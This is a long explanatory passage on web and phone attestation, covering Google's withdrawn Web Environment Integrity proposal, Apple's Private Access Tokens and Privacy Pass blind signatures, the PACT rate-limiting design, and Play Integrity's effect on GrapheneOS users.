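Someone would also have had to maintain the holdback. EFF saw a conflict of interest, because a tiny holdback would let Google's advertising business authenticate more clicks and charge more for them, whereas a larger one would mainly help competing browsers. In September, Philipp Pfeiffenberger, one of WEI's four authors, told the W3C meeting that the holdback "didn't go far enough". Neither browsers nor users had a reason to maintain it, and users could override it. A browser that quietly reduced its holdback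 would spare its users some puzzles and put pressure on its competitors to do the same. This weakness is more serious than the choice between 5% and 10% because it applies to any percentage.

### Rescorla's argument

Eric Rescorla, formerly of Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, argued on the blog Educated Guesswork that WEI would either achieve little or close the web. The argument depends on what the token covers.

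If the token shows only that a genuine device took part, it offers little protection against someone who controls the device. An attacker can buy one phone and have it sign tokens for bots running on other machines. At ten tokens a second, that phone would produce 864,000 a day. Because the token describes only the phone, the bots can run any software.

A rate limit on each device makes the attacker buy more phones. If a phone costs $50, lasts a year and is allowed to sign 1,000 tokens a day, a thousand tokens cost the attacker about 14 cents. Lauren Liberda, a critic in the Chromium discussion, put the going rate for getting past a thousand "I'm not a robot" boxes at €2.80 at worst. Using phones would cost about that much if the limit dropped to around 50 tokens a day. Rescorla noted that some people browse a great deal and would run into a limit that was too low. Pfeiffenberger told the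 W3C meeting that a limit tied to a $1,000 device costs attackers more than one tied to a $1 device. Honest users would also have to pay more for the device.

Rate limits don't stop someone from cheating in an online game, because a cheater needs only one device and one modified browser. To catch that player, the token must also identify the browser, and the game site must keep a list of browsers it trusts, which shuts out anyone who builds their own. The browser must also be unmodified, but Firefox alone has hundreds of settings, and extensions can change almost anything about how it behaves. The operating system has to be locked down as well, since it could otherwise be used to tamper with the browser. Rescorla suggested that Linux users would struggle to meet this requirement.

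Wiser and colleagues had promised that people could keep their extensions and that a modified browser could still request a token. Rescorla accepted that this was technically possible, but a site that let in a browser with unknown modifications would have no protection against cheating. The designers could have dropped the goal of stopping individual cheats. The only cheating in their list of uses was "large scale" cheating with fake clients, which a rate limit might reduce, although they wrote in their introduction that players want to know that their opponents' software enforces the rules. Rescorla thought that a system without this goal would resemble Apple's tokens, which he also considered bad, but less so than Google's proposal.

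Rescorla worried more about advertising than about games. Many people block advertisements, and many sites try to refuse service to those who do. The explainer did not list this as a use for WEI but did not rule it out, and sites would have had a large financial incentive to demand attestation for this purpose. In the holdback example, each person turned away cost the site 10 cents. But a visitor who blocks all the advertisements on an ad-funded site brings in no revenue, so the site loses nothing by turning that visitor away. Proving that a visitor had not blocked the advertisements would again require attesting the whole browser.

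The argument is strongest when the suspected attacker is the person using the device. Wiser and colleagues also described a case in which a criminal tricks a customer into installing a fake banking app. That customer wants the bank to notice, and Schoen's owner override would have preserved this kind of use of attestation.

### What Mozilla, Brave and the EFF objected to

Browsers had departed from openness once before. Until the early 2010s, sites played most video through Adobe Flash, which included copy protection. As browsers phased Flash out, Netflix and other streaming services refused to rely on the web's ordinary video feature, because users could save the films. They proposed Encrypted Media Extensions, which put a closed module inside the browser to decrypt and show the video. Mozilla, where Rescorla worked at the time, went along because other browsers were going to include the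 module and it wanted people to watch films in Firefox rather than switch. It did restrict the module's access to the user's computer. The episode suggests that a browser maker may drop its objections to a feature once competitors have adopted it and popular sites require it.

This time Mozilla refused early. gHacks' *Brave Browser won't support Google's Web Environment Integrity API* (2023) reported on 31 July that Brian Grinstead, a Firefox engineer, had confirmed Mozilla's opposition. Mozilla's statement, which trashhalo reposted in *Mozilla Standards Positions Opposes Web Integrity API*, rested on the principle that anything that implements the common standards is automatically part of the web, so no single party decides which devices, operating systems and browsers may take part. Mozilla had already set out this principle in its published vision for the web, where it contrasted the web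 with telephone and television networks that large companies control. A token requirement breaks the principle because the developer of a new browser can implement a public standard but cannot produce Google's signature.

Brave makes a browser based on Chromium, and its chief executive, Brendan Eich, announced that Brave would not ship WEI. In *Web Environment Integrity*, Snyder wrote that Brave objected because WEI would move power from users to large websites, including Google's own, and because it followed other Google proposals that had made it harder for people to filter web pages or block trackers. Brave could remove the code from its copy of Chromium, but this would not have protected its users from sites that demanded tokens, because those users' browsers could not have provided any.

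EFF argued, much as Schoen had for it in 2003, that the owner of a computer should decide what it reports to a site, whether or not the report is true. The group accepted that WEI might reduce fraud and cheating, but compared it to a shop handcuffing every customer to prevent theft. EFF did not want to ban attestation. A manufacturer of voting machines might use it to check machines in the field, for example, and a human rights worker might send attestations to a trusted expert to find out whether a government had broken into their phone. In both cases, the sender wants the recipient to know the truth.

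Google argued that doing nothing would also cause problems. In the GitHub reply, Wiser wrote that if browsers became more private without offering sites a replacement, sites might add more login requirements, fingerprinting and puzzles. WEI was meant to report on devices, not to single out browsers or extensions. Wiser also said WEI's response would not identify the browser, although the explainer had left this open.

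Martin Thomson of Mozilla questioned the privacy benefit at the W3C meeting, arguing that sites would probably keep fingerprinting and could use the new source of information to improve their fingerprints. Pfeiffenberger hoped that fingerprinting would decline over time and suggested that browsers could block some of it. When another participant asked about assistive technology, Pfeiffenberger called it critical but noted that it is also the first tool people use to automate browsers, which makes some disabled users hard to tell from bots.

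### Withdrawal and the narrower replacement

In July 2023, the argument escalated to threats and the publication of people's private details. Byers advised the team to ignore any forum that tolerated abuse, but also wrote on 28 July that the proposal did not meet Chromium's minimum standard and that he would not approve it as it stood. Some press coverage exaggerated the official opposition. One article reported that the W3C's Technical Architecture Group, which reviews the design of web standards, had written a critique. Moon (2023), a member of the group, replied that it had done nothing official about WEI.

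In September, Pfeiffenberger told the W3C meeting that Google was "stopping exploration of WEI on the web". One lesson he presented was never to ship anything that required particular browsers or configurations. Nick Doty, credited in the explainer with identifying concerns in an earlier draft, pointed out that people had raised the objections about openness before the public outcry. On 2 November 2023, Wiser announced that the team would no longer pursue WEI and would remove its code from Chromium.

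Tom Jones, who worked on digital wallets, regretted the decision but thought Google should have started with the server, which should prove itself to the visitor before it asks for any data. Michaela Merz had made a related suggestion in May, that browsers should warn users when someone had altered a site's code. Wiser answered that this was a check in the opposite direction from WEI. Some AI companies now attest their servers to users in roughly this way (see "AI services that prove how they handle user data").

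Google kept a smaller part of the idea for WebViews, which let Android apps display web pages. An app can read and alter the pages it displays this way, so a dishonest app can tamper with a video or misrepresent its source. On the day of the withdrawal, Android Developers Blog's *Increasing trust for embedded media* (2023) announced an experimental Android WebView Media Integrity API, which Google would test with selected media companies in early 2024. The API gives the company that supplies the video or audio a verdict on the device and the app, without any user or device identifier. Google had no plans to offer it in browsers or for anything but embedded media.

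The change of scope removes much of the original objection, because attestation now guards against dishonest app developers and does not affect the user's choice of browser. App developers could already use Google's attestation service, Play Integrity, and pass the results to media companies. Some dependence on Google remains, since the feature works only on Android devices with Google's software. The app's developer also has more control over the feature than the phone's owner. According to Android Developers' *WebViewMediaIntegrityApiStatusConfig*, the feature is on by default and shares the app's name, but the developer can hide the name or turn the feature off, for all sites or for particular ones.

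The dispute over browsers has since resumed. In April 2026, *Introducing Google Cloud Fraud Defense, the next evolution of reCAPTCHA* (Zhen, 2026) announced a successor to Google's widely used bot check. CyberInsider reported that the developers of GrapheneOS, an independent version of Android, linked the successor's new verification step to WEI (see "Phone attestation in practice").

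## Apple's Private Access Tokens and Mozilla's alternative

Apple brought attestation to websites in June 2022, ten months before Google proposed Web Environment Integrity (WEI), and few people objected. Its Private Access Tokens let an iPhone or Mac show a website that it is a genuine Apple device without revealing which one it is. The tokens use a protocol called Privacy Pass, which addresses much of the privacy objection to attestation but still lets the device's maker decide which devices pass. In June 2026, Mozilla and several other companies announced work on a design that uses similar cryptography and does not depend on attestation.

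### How Privacy Pass works

Engineers developed Privacy Pass in 2018 for users of Tor, a network that hides where its users connect from. Cloudflare, a company that shields websites from attacks, kept showing them CAPTCHAs, the puzzles meant to stop bots. With Privacy Pass, someone who solved one puzzle received several tokens and could use them on later visits instead of solving more. A cookie could also have recorded that a visitor had solved a puzzle, but it would have let sites recognise the visitor every time.

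Davidson, Iyengar and Wood (2024), in *The Privacy Pass Architecture*, describe a general version, in which other checks can replace the puzzle.

1. The browser requests a page, and the site answers with a challenge naming an issuer whose tokens it accepts.
2. If the browser has no suitable token, it goes through whatever check that issuer requires, such as a puzzle or a device attestation.
3. The browser makes up a random token, disguises it and sends the disguised version to the issuer, which signs it.
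4. The browser removes the disguise and is left with a valid signature on the original token.
5. The site checks the signature with the issuer's public key, makes sure that nobody has spent the token already, and lets the browser in.

The third and fourth steps use a blind signature, an idea from the cryptographer David Chaum. *Anonymous credentials an illustrated primer* (2026) treats his work in the 1980s as the start of the field. In one common version, the issuer publishes two numbers, n and e, and keeps a third, d, secret. It chooses them so that raising a number to the power e and then to the power d gives back the original number, when only the remainder after division by n is kept at each step. An ordinary signature on a token t is tᵈ. Anyone can check the signature by raising it to the power e, which should give t.

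To get a signature on t without revealing it, the browser picks a random number r and sends the issuer

t × rᵉ mod n

The issuer raises this to the power d and returns tᵈ × r, because the two powers applied to r cancel. The browser divides by r to get tᵈ.

In a small example, n = 33, e = 3 and d = 7. The browser's token is 5 and its random number is 2, so it calculates 5 × 2³ = 40, divides by 33 and sends the remainder, 7. The issuer calculates 7⁷, divides by 33 and returns the remainder, 28. The browser divides 28 by its random number to get the signature, 14. The site later receives the token and signature, and checks that 14³ = 2,744 leaves a remainder of 5, the token, when divided by 33.

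The issuer saw 7 and 28, while the site saw 5 and 14. Comparing notes would not help them, because other tokens could have produced the same 7. A token of 26 with a random number of 32 would have done so, for instance. (With numbers this small, anyone could work out d. Real issuers use an n of several hundred digits.)

### What Apple added

Apple developed its tokens with engineers from Google, Fastly and Cloudflare, according to Popular Science's *How Apple wants to kill those annoying CAPTCHA tests*. The tokens replace the CAPTCHA puzzle with an attestation. Apple is the attestation authority, which Davidson and colleagues call the "attester". The device authenticates itself to Apple with certificates from its Secure Enclave, a protected part of its processor. According to Educated Guesswork, Apple checks that the hardware is a valid Apple product, that the user's iCloud account is in good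 standing and, optionally, that the device has not exceeded a rate limit. A separate issuer, such as Cloudflare, then signs the disguised token.

Fastly's *Private Access Tokens* explains how this divides the information.

| Party | What it learns | What the design hides from it |
|---|---|---|
| Apple | Which device and account want a token | Which website the token is for |
| The issuer | That Apple approved some device | Which device it was, and the token itself |
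| The website | That some approved device is visiting | Which device it is, and whether it has visited before |

Each device gets a limited batch of single-use tokens, which Apple renews from time to time. Apple can keep count because it can identify the device, so someone who runs bots on ten iPhones gets ten batches. WEI's engineers had considered giving sites a signal to help them limit use per device, but sites don't need one under Apple's design.

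Experts disagree somewhat about how well the split protects users. Davidson and colleagues aim to prevent a site from tracing a token back to its issuance, even with help from the issuer and the authority. Dennis Jackson, a cryptography engineer at Mozilla, writes that the authority and the issuer could track Apple's users by colluding.

The algebra supports Davidson and colleagues on the token itself, but the companies also have other records. Apple knows which device asked for a token, and in some designs the issuer can see from the request which site the token is for. If Apple and the issuer pooled this information, they could build a browsing history without looking at any tokens. Timing can also link a user to a visit. If a site requires a token made for that particular visit, the device has to fetch it on the spot, so a request in Apple's log at 10:04:07 probably belongs to a visit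 at 10:04:08. Davidson and colleagues therefore make the protection depend on who runs each part and whether those parties share data. They also warn that a dishonest site could link visits by giving one person an issuer key that nobody else receives.

### Why the tokens drew less protest than WEI

A Private Access Token does not identify the browser, so a site cannot use it to admit Safari and refuse Firefox. WEI's engineers had left open whether their token would identify the browser.

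The tokens were also poorly suited to shutting people out. Changelog's *How Apple could kill CAPTCHAs* noted that they worked only on Apple's devices and that people on Android or Windows might have to keep solving puzzles for a while. In the invented example from the previous section, a site's human visitors were worth $100,000 a month and its bots cost it at most $24,000. If 30% of those visitors' value came from people on Apple devices, blocking everyone else would lose the site $70,000 a month to save at most $24,000. Google's plan was more threatening because it could have raised the share of people with tokens close to the point where a site could block everyone else without losing money.

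The presentation probably helped as well. Apple's invitation to developers, *Challenge* (2022), promoted the tokens as a way to show people fewer CAPTCHAs, and *Private Access Tokens* announced on launch day that Cloudflare's customers would benefit automatically. People without Apple devices would notice no change. Apple was also announcing a feature for its next operating systems, whereas Google had published an unfinished proposal and asked for comments.

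These reasons depend on the tokens staying optional and fairly rare. They would be weaker if Google and Microsoft issued equivalent tokens and sites came to expect one from everyone.

### Two opposite complaints

Mozilla objects to what a Private Access Token certifies. Apple can vouch for a device only because Apple, not the owner, has the final say over what software it runs. The token hides the owner's identity, but it still shows a site that, in Jackson's words, "you are locked into Apple's rules for what counts as acceptable software".

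An obvious remedy would be to let other organisations vouch for people. A rate limit must be tied to something scarce, so that an attacker cannot get a new allowance just by creating a new identity. iPhones are scarce, but so are phone numbers, paid subscriptions and accounts kept in good standing for years.

Privacy Pass makes this difficult. Suppose a bank and a newspaper each set up an issuer. A site can see which issuer signed a token, so a token from the bank shows the site that the visitor has an account there. A site that could find out every issuer a visitor has dealt with could use that list to fingerprint the visitor.

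The bank and the newspaper could share an issuer instead, but they would have to agree on standards with each other and with every site that accepts the tokens. Schlesinger, Jackson and Meunier (2026), in *Moderation of unLinkable Endorsements (MoLE) Architecture*, add that organisations whose approval is valuable have little incentive to tie their reputation to those whose approval is worth little. Collusion is also a problem, because in an open system anyone could both vouch for people and issue the tokens. Apple's users can at least see that Apple and Cloudflare are different companies. Jackson concludes that wider use of Apple's design would tie access to the web to expensive hardware from a few vendors.

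Google's engineers had complained that Apple's tokens hide too much. Suppose a criminal gets tokens for a thousand hacked iPhones. Websites will see spam with valid tokens, but they cannot tell Apple which devices sent it, and Apple cannot tell which of its approvals were mistakes. Sites find it equally hard to report honest users whom Apple wrongly rejects. Wiser and colleagues believed that attackers would make any attestation system less effective over time unless its operator could keep correcting it. They wanted to allow inspection of a limited number of attestations, with public reporting and audits, while still preventing large-scale tracking.

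Their complaint is fair, and it applies to any system that hides users well, because concealing a token's holder more effectively also limits what anyone can learn from the token's misuse.

### What a website needs to know

Mozilla's *Keeping the web open and private in the bot era* argues that bots do harm because they operate at scale. A site that wants to stop them only needs to know whether a visitor is staying within a reasonable rate limit, which is far less than attestation proves. The site does not need to know who the visitor is or what software the visitor runs.

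More generally, a designer can ask what the relying party needs to know and prove only that. The answer varies a good deal.

| Concern | Narrowest claim that is enough |
|---|---|
| A forum wants to prevent spam in bulk | This visitor is within the rate limit |
| A shop may not sell alcohol to children | This customer is an adult |
| A game site wants to catch a single cheat | This player runs an approved, unmodified client |
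| A hospital wants to keep malware away from its records | This laptop runs approved software |

The forum and the shop can do without attestation, but the game site and the hospital can't, because they need to know the state of the machine itself. For those two, cryptography can at most hide whose machine it is.

The principle also doesn't settle which needs are legitimate. A site that wants to turn away ad blocker users needs to know about the whole browser, so even the narrowest claim that would meet that need is very broad.

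### Following one visitor through PACT

At a W3C workshop in May 2026, Mozilla, Cloudflare, the Chrome team and others sketched Private Access Control Tokens (PACT), a design for problems like the forum's. Constantin (2026), in *Cloudflare teams up with Chrome, Firefox, and Edge*, reported on 22 June that Cloudflare, Mozilla, Google and Microsoft were developing it, but did not list Apple among them.

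Suppose Ana subscribes to a VPN, which hides her network address from the sites she visits. Many sites block VPNs because bots use them too.

The VPN company acts as an Anchor, a party that already has a relationship with Ana and can vouch for her. While she is logged in, it gives her browser two tokens called Endorsements. It signs them blindly, so it will not recognise them later.

Ana then visits a newspaper's website for the first time. The newspaper acts as its own Moderator, the party that sets and enforces the rate limit, though it could have hired an outside company instead. It accepts Endorsements from three Anchors: the VPN company, a bank and an email provider. Ana's browser spends one Endorsement and proves that it came from one of the three without revealing which, a technique Mozilla calls issuer blinding.

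The proof has three parts, one for each Anchor, and the browser must answer a number in each part. It can fake a part if it chooses that part's number in advance. But the three numbers must add up to a total that the browser cannot predict, such as 50. If it has prepared fakes for the bank and the email provider with the numbers 12 and 30, the VPN company's number must be 8, and the browser needs a real Endorsement from the VPN company to answer it. The newspaper cannot tell which part is real. The proof also reveals a serial number that Ana's browser chose, so the newspaper can refuse the same Endorsement if it is used again.

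In return, the newspaper issues a Credential with a hidden counter. The leading candidate for this is a scheme called anonymous credit tokens. If the counter stands at c, and the newspaper charges s credits for a request and gives back t for good behaviour, the new value is

c − s + t

The browser proves that c is at least s. The newspaper chooses s and t but never learns c. It might set everyone's starting c to 20.

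| What happens | What the newspaper learns | Hidden counter afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's browser spends an Endorsement | One of three Anchors vouched for this visitor | 20 |
| Ana opens an article, which costs 1 | The counter was at least 1 | 19 |
| Ana posts a useful comment, which costs 5 and earns 10 | The counter was at least 5 | 24 |
| A program on Ana's computer tries to copy the archive, which costs 50 | No valid proof arrived | 24 |

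Each Credential works once, and the newspaper replaces it with a new one carrying the updated total. The newspaper cannot tell from the Credentials whether the same person opened the article and commented. If it decides a visitor is abusive, it can decline to send a replacement.

An AI agent that browses on Ana's behalf can use her Credentials, and she then bears the consequences of what it does. The company that runs the agent can instead become an Anchor for its agents, and each site can decide whether to accept it. Someone without an Endorsement could still get a Credential by solving a CAPTCHA or logging in.

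Schlesinger and colleagues intend users' privacy to hold even if Anchors and Moderators collude, which is the main improvement on Apple's tokens. If the VPN company and the newspaper compared all their records, they still couldn't match an Endorsement to Ana from the cryptography alone, though network addresses and timing could identify her. The design discourages browsers from fetching an Endorsement only when the newspaper asks for one, because that would recreate the problem with Apple's log.

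### What the designers have not solved

PACT is still at an early stage. Manic (2026), in *Cloudflare's PACT Is Not Live Yet*, wrote on 31 July that websites could not use it yet. On 6 July, Schlesinger of Google, Jackson of Mozilla and Meunier of Cloudflare submitted draft standards to the IETF under the name MoLE. The IETF has set up a mailing list to discuss the drafts, but no working group has adopted them, and they expire on 7 January 2027 unless renewed. Schlesinger, Jackson and Meunier (2026), in *MoLE Protocols*, warn that the methods "are not final", and they have yet to write most of the sections on privacy and security.

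One unsolved problem is how a site can judge an Anchor it can't identify. If the email provider starts selling Endorsements to spammers, the newspaper will notice more spam but won't know where it comes from. Google raised the same problem with Apple's tokens, but it is harder to solve here because the site doesn't even know which organisation vouched for the user.

Mozilla's answer is to count only the total number of abuse reports. To report a 1 against the email provider, a browser can split the 1 into two random-looking numbers, such as 37 and 64, which add up to 101 and leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 100. It sends one number to each of two servers. Each server adds up the numbers it receives from all browsers, and only the combined total shows how many reports there were. The newspaper could then drop an Anchor with a bad record. But the two servers must not share their raw numbers,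 so part of the system again relies on two parties not colluding. The email provider would learn that it had made mistakes but not which accounts to close. The section on this feedback in the July architecture draft is a single to-do note.

The weakest Anchor also limits how many requests everyone can start with. The newspaper might want to give bank customers 100 requests at the start and people with a free email account only 5, but it cannot tell them apart, so it must give both the same limit. Schlesinger and colleagues calculate an abuser's total access as X × E, where X is the number of requests one Credential allows before the Moderator cuts it off, and E is the number of Endorsements the abuser holds. With 1,000 free email accounts and 100 requests each, a spammer gets 100,000 requests. If the newspaper lowers the limit to 5, the spammer gets 5,000, but Ana also starts with 5 and has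 to earn the rest.

The newspaper could instead stop accepting the email provider. Many sites would probably do this. A site that cannot easily evaluate small Anchors has good reason to accept only a few large ones, which could become new gatekeepers. People without a bank account or a subscription would then have to solve puzzles again. Dropping Anchors also weakens privacy, since a Moderator that accepts only one knows which Anchor vouched for a user. A dishonest Moderator could hide this by adding invented Anchors to its list, and the drafts do not yet explain how a browser would detect them.

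Moderation may also become concentrated among a few providers, because a moderator that serves thousands of sites is more effective than a newspaper working alone. It sees more behaviour and can apply a single limit across all the sites. It could also cut a visitor off from all of them at once. CBINEWS's *Cloudflare联手主流浏览器，帮网站区分欢迎与不受欢迎的访客* (2026), a Chinese trade report, warned that PACT sorts traffic into welcome and unwelcome, and that people might end up negotiating with publishers for access.

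The drafts allow Apple or Google to become an Anchor that vouches for attested devices, and they allow a site to accept only those Anchors. Mozilla relies on each site being free to choose differently, a freedom that Apple's design does not offer to the same extent. The drafts also include a measure similar to WEI's holdback. When a site requests a Credential but does not require one, browsers should sometimes ignore the request at random, so that sites keep working for people who have none. This measure shares the holdback's weakness, because browser makers would have to maintain it voluntarily.

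## Phone attestation in practice: Play Integrity, reCAPTCHA and the EU age check

App developers were already using attestation on phones while engineers argued over it for the web. Google lets an Android app check whether it is running on an approved phone, and Apple does the same for iPhone apps. Most people pass these checks without noticing. People who have replaced or modified their phone's operating system often fail, and in 2025 and 2026 some of them reported losing access to bank apps, payments, digital identity documents and remote control of their cars.

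### Google's three verdicts

Google's phone attestation service, Play Integrity, replaced SafetyNet, which Google shut down in January 2025, according to Consumer Rights Wiki's *Google Play Integrity locks out alternative operating systems* (2026).

Suppose a bank wants to check a customer's phone before a transfer. The bank's app requests a verdict, Google signs one, and the bank's server reads it and decides what to do. Google's *Improved verdicts in Android 13 and later devices* explains that the verdict identifies the app and shows whether Google Play installed it and whether the phone is a "genuine and certified Android device". The bank sees these conclusions but not the measurements behind them.

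Google grades the phone at three levels. On Android 13 or later, they have had these requirements since May 2025:

| Verdict | What the phone needs |
|---|---|
| Basic | A hardware-backed attestation key. The owner may have unlocked the bootloader and installed any version of Android |
| Device | A locked bootloader and a manufacturer's version of Android that Google has certified |
| Strong | Everything the device verdict needs, plus security updates from the last year |

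Until this change, only the strong verdict always relied on hardware. Owners of modified phones could often get the device verdict by making their software imitate a certified version. Google announced stricter rules in December 2024, let developers opt in, and switched everyone over in May 2025. Android Authority's *Google Play's latest security change may break many Android apps* (2025) quotes a Google manager as saying the switch came with "no additional developer work required". Dining, medical, gaming, banking and payment apps were among those likely to stop working on modified phones. Getting around the strong verdict now requires a signing key leaked from a real phone (see "What happens when attestations are forged").

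Google estimated that the stricter rules would reduce device verdicts by about 0.4% and strong verdicts by about 14.5%. The change also improved privacy, because Google could collect about 90% fewer signals from each phone to reach its default verdict.

Google says that apps using Play Integrity have over 80% less unauthorised use than other apps. This probably overstates what the phone check achieves, because developers who adopt the service may take more care over security in general, and because the service also checks the app itself and whether the user got it from Google Play.

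### What certification means

Google describes a certified phone as one with "predictable software" that has passed hundreds of compatibility tests, follows Android's security model and came with Google's anti-malware tools. According to A-SIT Plus, which documents a tool for checking Android attestations, the phone must also have launched with a licence for Google Mobile Services, the package that includes the Play Store. GrapheneOS, which develops a version of Android with extra protection against attacks, says the licence terms force manufacturers to include Google's Chrome browser. A phone can therefore fail for commercial as well as technical reasons.

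Certification is also a poor guide to whether a phone has recent security fixes. The table applies Google's rules to four phones.

| Phone | Basic | Device | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certified, Android 15, updated last month | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Certified, Android 14, last updated two years ago | Yes | Yes | No |
| Certified, Android 12, last updated four years ago | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google Pixel running GrapheneOS, updated last week | Yes | No | No |

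The third phone does better than the second because Google requires recent updates only on Android 13 and later (Keverenge, 2026, *GrapheneOS calls out Google over the shortage of Google Wallet alternatives*). Developers can correct for this by checking the phone's Android version, which Google offers as an optional part of the verdict. GrapheneOS complains that Google accepts phones that have gone ten years without a security patch, and Google's published rules support the substance of that complaint.

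### Apple's App Attest and the Mac

Apple's counterpart to Play Integrity is App Attest. Apple's *Secure your apps with App Attest* (2026) describes how it works.

1. The app asks the phone to create a key pair in its Secure Enclave. The private key stays there.
2. The developer's server sends a challenge. An Apple service checks data that the phone recorded when it started, and returns a certificate showing that the key belongs to a particular app on genuine Apple hardware.
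3. The server stores the public key. From then on, the app can sign its messages with the private key.

Each signed message carries a counter that must go up every time, so an attacker cannot record a message and send it again. The phone signs these messages without contacting Apple.

iPhones run only Apple's operating system, so App Attest has no alternative system like GrapheneOS to exclude there. Macs give their owners more freedom, and App Attest did not support them until macOS 27. On a Mac, each key comes with a policy that requires two security settings. One of them, System Integrity Protection, blocks unauthorised code and protects system files. Both are on by default, but an owner can turn them off, and a developer's server can detect this and refuse to deal with the Mac. As Schoen argued about PCs in 2003, the server cannot distinguish whether the owner made the change deliberately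 or an attacker did.

Some developers are pleased, including Simon Støvring, who welcomed the ability to protect the servers behind a Mac app's "intelligence and sharing features" (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *Attestation News*).

Apple warns that a compromised device can act as a broker, producing valid attestations for modified apps on other devices. It therefore gives developers a rough count of how many keys their app has attested on one device in the past 30 days. A count of two may only mean that someone reinstalled the app, whereas 400 would suggest a broker. Apple recommends, but does not require, that developers avoid blocking people on this number alone and give users who fail attestation limited access with closer monitoring.

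### Why GrapheneOS fails Google's check

GrapheneOS runs on Google's Pixel phones, and Keverenge reports that a Motorola model will join them in 2027. GrapheneOS can use the attestation hardware in these phones. A standard Android feature called key attestation lets any app create a key in the phone's secure hardware and get a certificate for it. The certificate also describes the phone, including its Android version, its latest security update and whether its bootloader is locked.

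On a GrapheneOS phone, the certificate shows that the phone checked its operating system against a key other than the manufacturer's, and gives that key's fingerprint. GrapheneOS's *Attestation compatibility guide* lists the correct fingerprints. A bank that adds them to its allowlist can accept GrapheneOS without asking Google for a verdict, though it has to add new fingerprints when GrapheneOS supports new phones.

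This would remove Google's control over the choice of operating system, but Google would still vouch for the hardware. The certificate chain normally ends in a Google key, and Google's *Verify hardware-backed key pairs with key attestation* tells developers not to fully trust a chain that ends anywhere else. GrapheneOS points out that the interface also permits other roots of trust.

Play Integrity gives GrapheneOS only the basic verdict, and a bank has some reason to want a stronger one. Google says it cannot rule out that a phone with only the basic verdict is acting as a proxy for a simulated one. A bank that relies on Play Integrity alone cannot distinguish a well-maintained GrapheneOS phone from a badly compromised phone, because both may get the same verdict.

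### What users lost and what the companies said

The GrapheneOS project says that Revolut, a financial company that operates mainly through its app, tried to block the operating system in January 2025 and that login problems returned in August 2026 (Horne, 2026, *GrapheneOS isn't pulling any punches in its beef with Revolut*). The project called Revolut negligent for doing this while still supporting Android 9, which dates from 2018. Revolut did not comment on the allegations but said its app fully supports Android and iOS.

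In 2026, Volkswagen owners with GrapheneOS on their phones reported that they could no longer control their cars from the company's app. According to Consumer Rights Wiki, Volkswagen's support staff replied that the app relies on "security-relevant system components and certified Android standards" and does not support systems such as GrapheneOS. The GrapheneOS project urged owners to leave one-star reviews in Google's app store (Antipov, 2026, *GrapheneOS призывает к бунту*).

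Google Wallet also refuses contactless payments on such phones. Many GrapheneOS users can pay with other apps. Keverenge lists Curve Pay in Britain and the European Economic Area, PayPal in Germany and Mercado Pago in Latin America, among others. North America has few alternatives, and by the project's count about 35% of GrapheneOS users live there, compared with 50% in Europe.

The best-documented case is in the Netherlands, where the European payment system Wero is gradually replacing iDEAL, a common way to pay in online shops. In October 2026, customers of ASN Bank and its sister SNS Bank began reporting that Wero payments failed on GrapheneOS, sometimes or always, although at least one could still see their accounts. *Wero payments and Play Integrity checks in the Dutch ASN Bank app* (anoni.net community, 2026) collects the replies that customers received. ASN wrote that it could not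 guarantee secure payments because alternative operating systems bypass or replace built-in protections. Wero's operator, the European Payments Initiative (EPI), wrote that it was concentrating on the most widely used platforms and that this might exclude some people.

EPI also gave a technical reason, arguing that key attestation proves a key is in secure hardware but cannot verify the app or the running operating system. Play Integrity combines information about the phone, the system and the app.

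The documentation mostly supports GrapheneOS on this point. Google describes key attestation as "a strong signal of hardware-backed boot integrity", and A-SIT Plus lists the operating system's version and boot state among the certificate's contents. According to GrapheneOS's guide, the certificate also identifies the app and the key that signed it. Because the operating system supplies the app's identity, a bank can rely on that identity only after checking the operating system, which it can do using the same certificate.

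EPI's arguments about convenience and extra information are stronger. Play Integrity can also report unusual activity on a phone or apps that might be watching the screen, and a bank that uses it does not have to maintain a list of fingerprints. These are reasons for a bank to prefer Google's service, but they don't explain why it could not use key attestation for customers whom the service rejects. Users have reported making Wero payments on GrapheneOS through two other banks, Triodos and N26, although neither bank has confirmed this. If the reports are right, preventing fraud on Wero may not require excluding GrapheneOS.

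### Who writes the list, and whether there should be one

GrapheneOS makes two complaints that call for different remedies. It objects that Google decides which operating systems pass while competing with some of them and earning money from the licences. It also argues that services should never refuse people because of their hardware or operating system.

If Google added GrapheneOS to its list, existing users could pay with Google Wallet, and the complaint about Google's choice would be much weaker. But a list written by Google, a bank or a public authority would still leave out a modified copy of GrapheneOS that someone compiled at home.

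The existing alternatives to Play Integrity mostly change who decides which operating systems are accepted. In *Proposal platform integrity as an alternative to Play Integrity*, a GrapheneOS forum user suggests that each app developer keep a list of accepted operating systems and check phones against it without contacting Google. This would spread the decisions among thousands of developers. But many small companies would probably hire someone else to maintain their lists, so a few suppliers could end up deciding for everyone.

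Several European companies are promoting a shared system called Unified Attestation. GrapheneOS rejects it as another way to shut out competitors and considers it "far worse" than Android's own interface.

Even key attestation with open lists would help GrapheneOS more than its rivals. The project's checking tool, Auditor, can verify other operating systems if their keys are on its list. But according to the tool's website, attestation.app, most alternative systems do not fully support the verified start-up that Auditor relies on, and most phones do not allow verified start-up with a key other than the manufacturer's. A user of LineageOS, another independent version of Android, could therefore remain excluded even under a neutral rule.

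Competition law is better suited to the complaint about Google's power over the list. In November 2026, GrapheneOS accused Google of using its licence contracts to discourage phone makers from working with the project, and said it wanted to talk to the US Justice Department. *GrapheneOS accuse Google de menacer les fabricants de smartphones* (Claessens, 2026) and *GrapheneOS Accuses Google of Kneecapping Android Partners With Pixel Exclusives* (Rudra, 2026) reported the accusation, which remains unproven.

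In July 2026 the EU ordered Google to open Android to rival AI assistants (Stan, 2026, *EU forces Google to open Android under Digital Markets Act*) and fined it again over its search engine and app store (Bonggolto, 2026, *EU hits Google with another $1B fine*). In June, Britain's competition authority moved against Apple's and Google's control of app payments (Euronews, 2026, *UK watchdog moves to break Apple and Google's grip on app payments*). None of these actions deals with Google's choice of which phones pass attestation.

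### A phone check for desktop visitors

Google's reCAPTCHA provides many of the web's "I'm not a robot" tests. In April 2026, Google added a test called Mobile Verification, which can involve a phone even for someone browsing on a desktop computer.

When reCAPTCHA flags a desktop visitor as suspicious, the page can display a QR code. The visitor scans it with a phone, the phone completes a check with Google, and the visitor can continue on the desktop. Zhen presented this as a response to AI agents, which can increasingly pass for human visitors, and said it should make automated fraud "economically unviable". Google says the platform that includes reCAPTCHA protects over 14 million domains, but that figure doesn't measure how many use the QR code.

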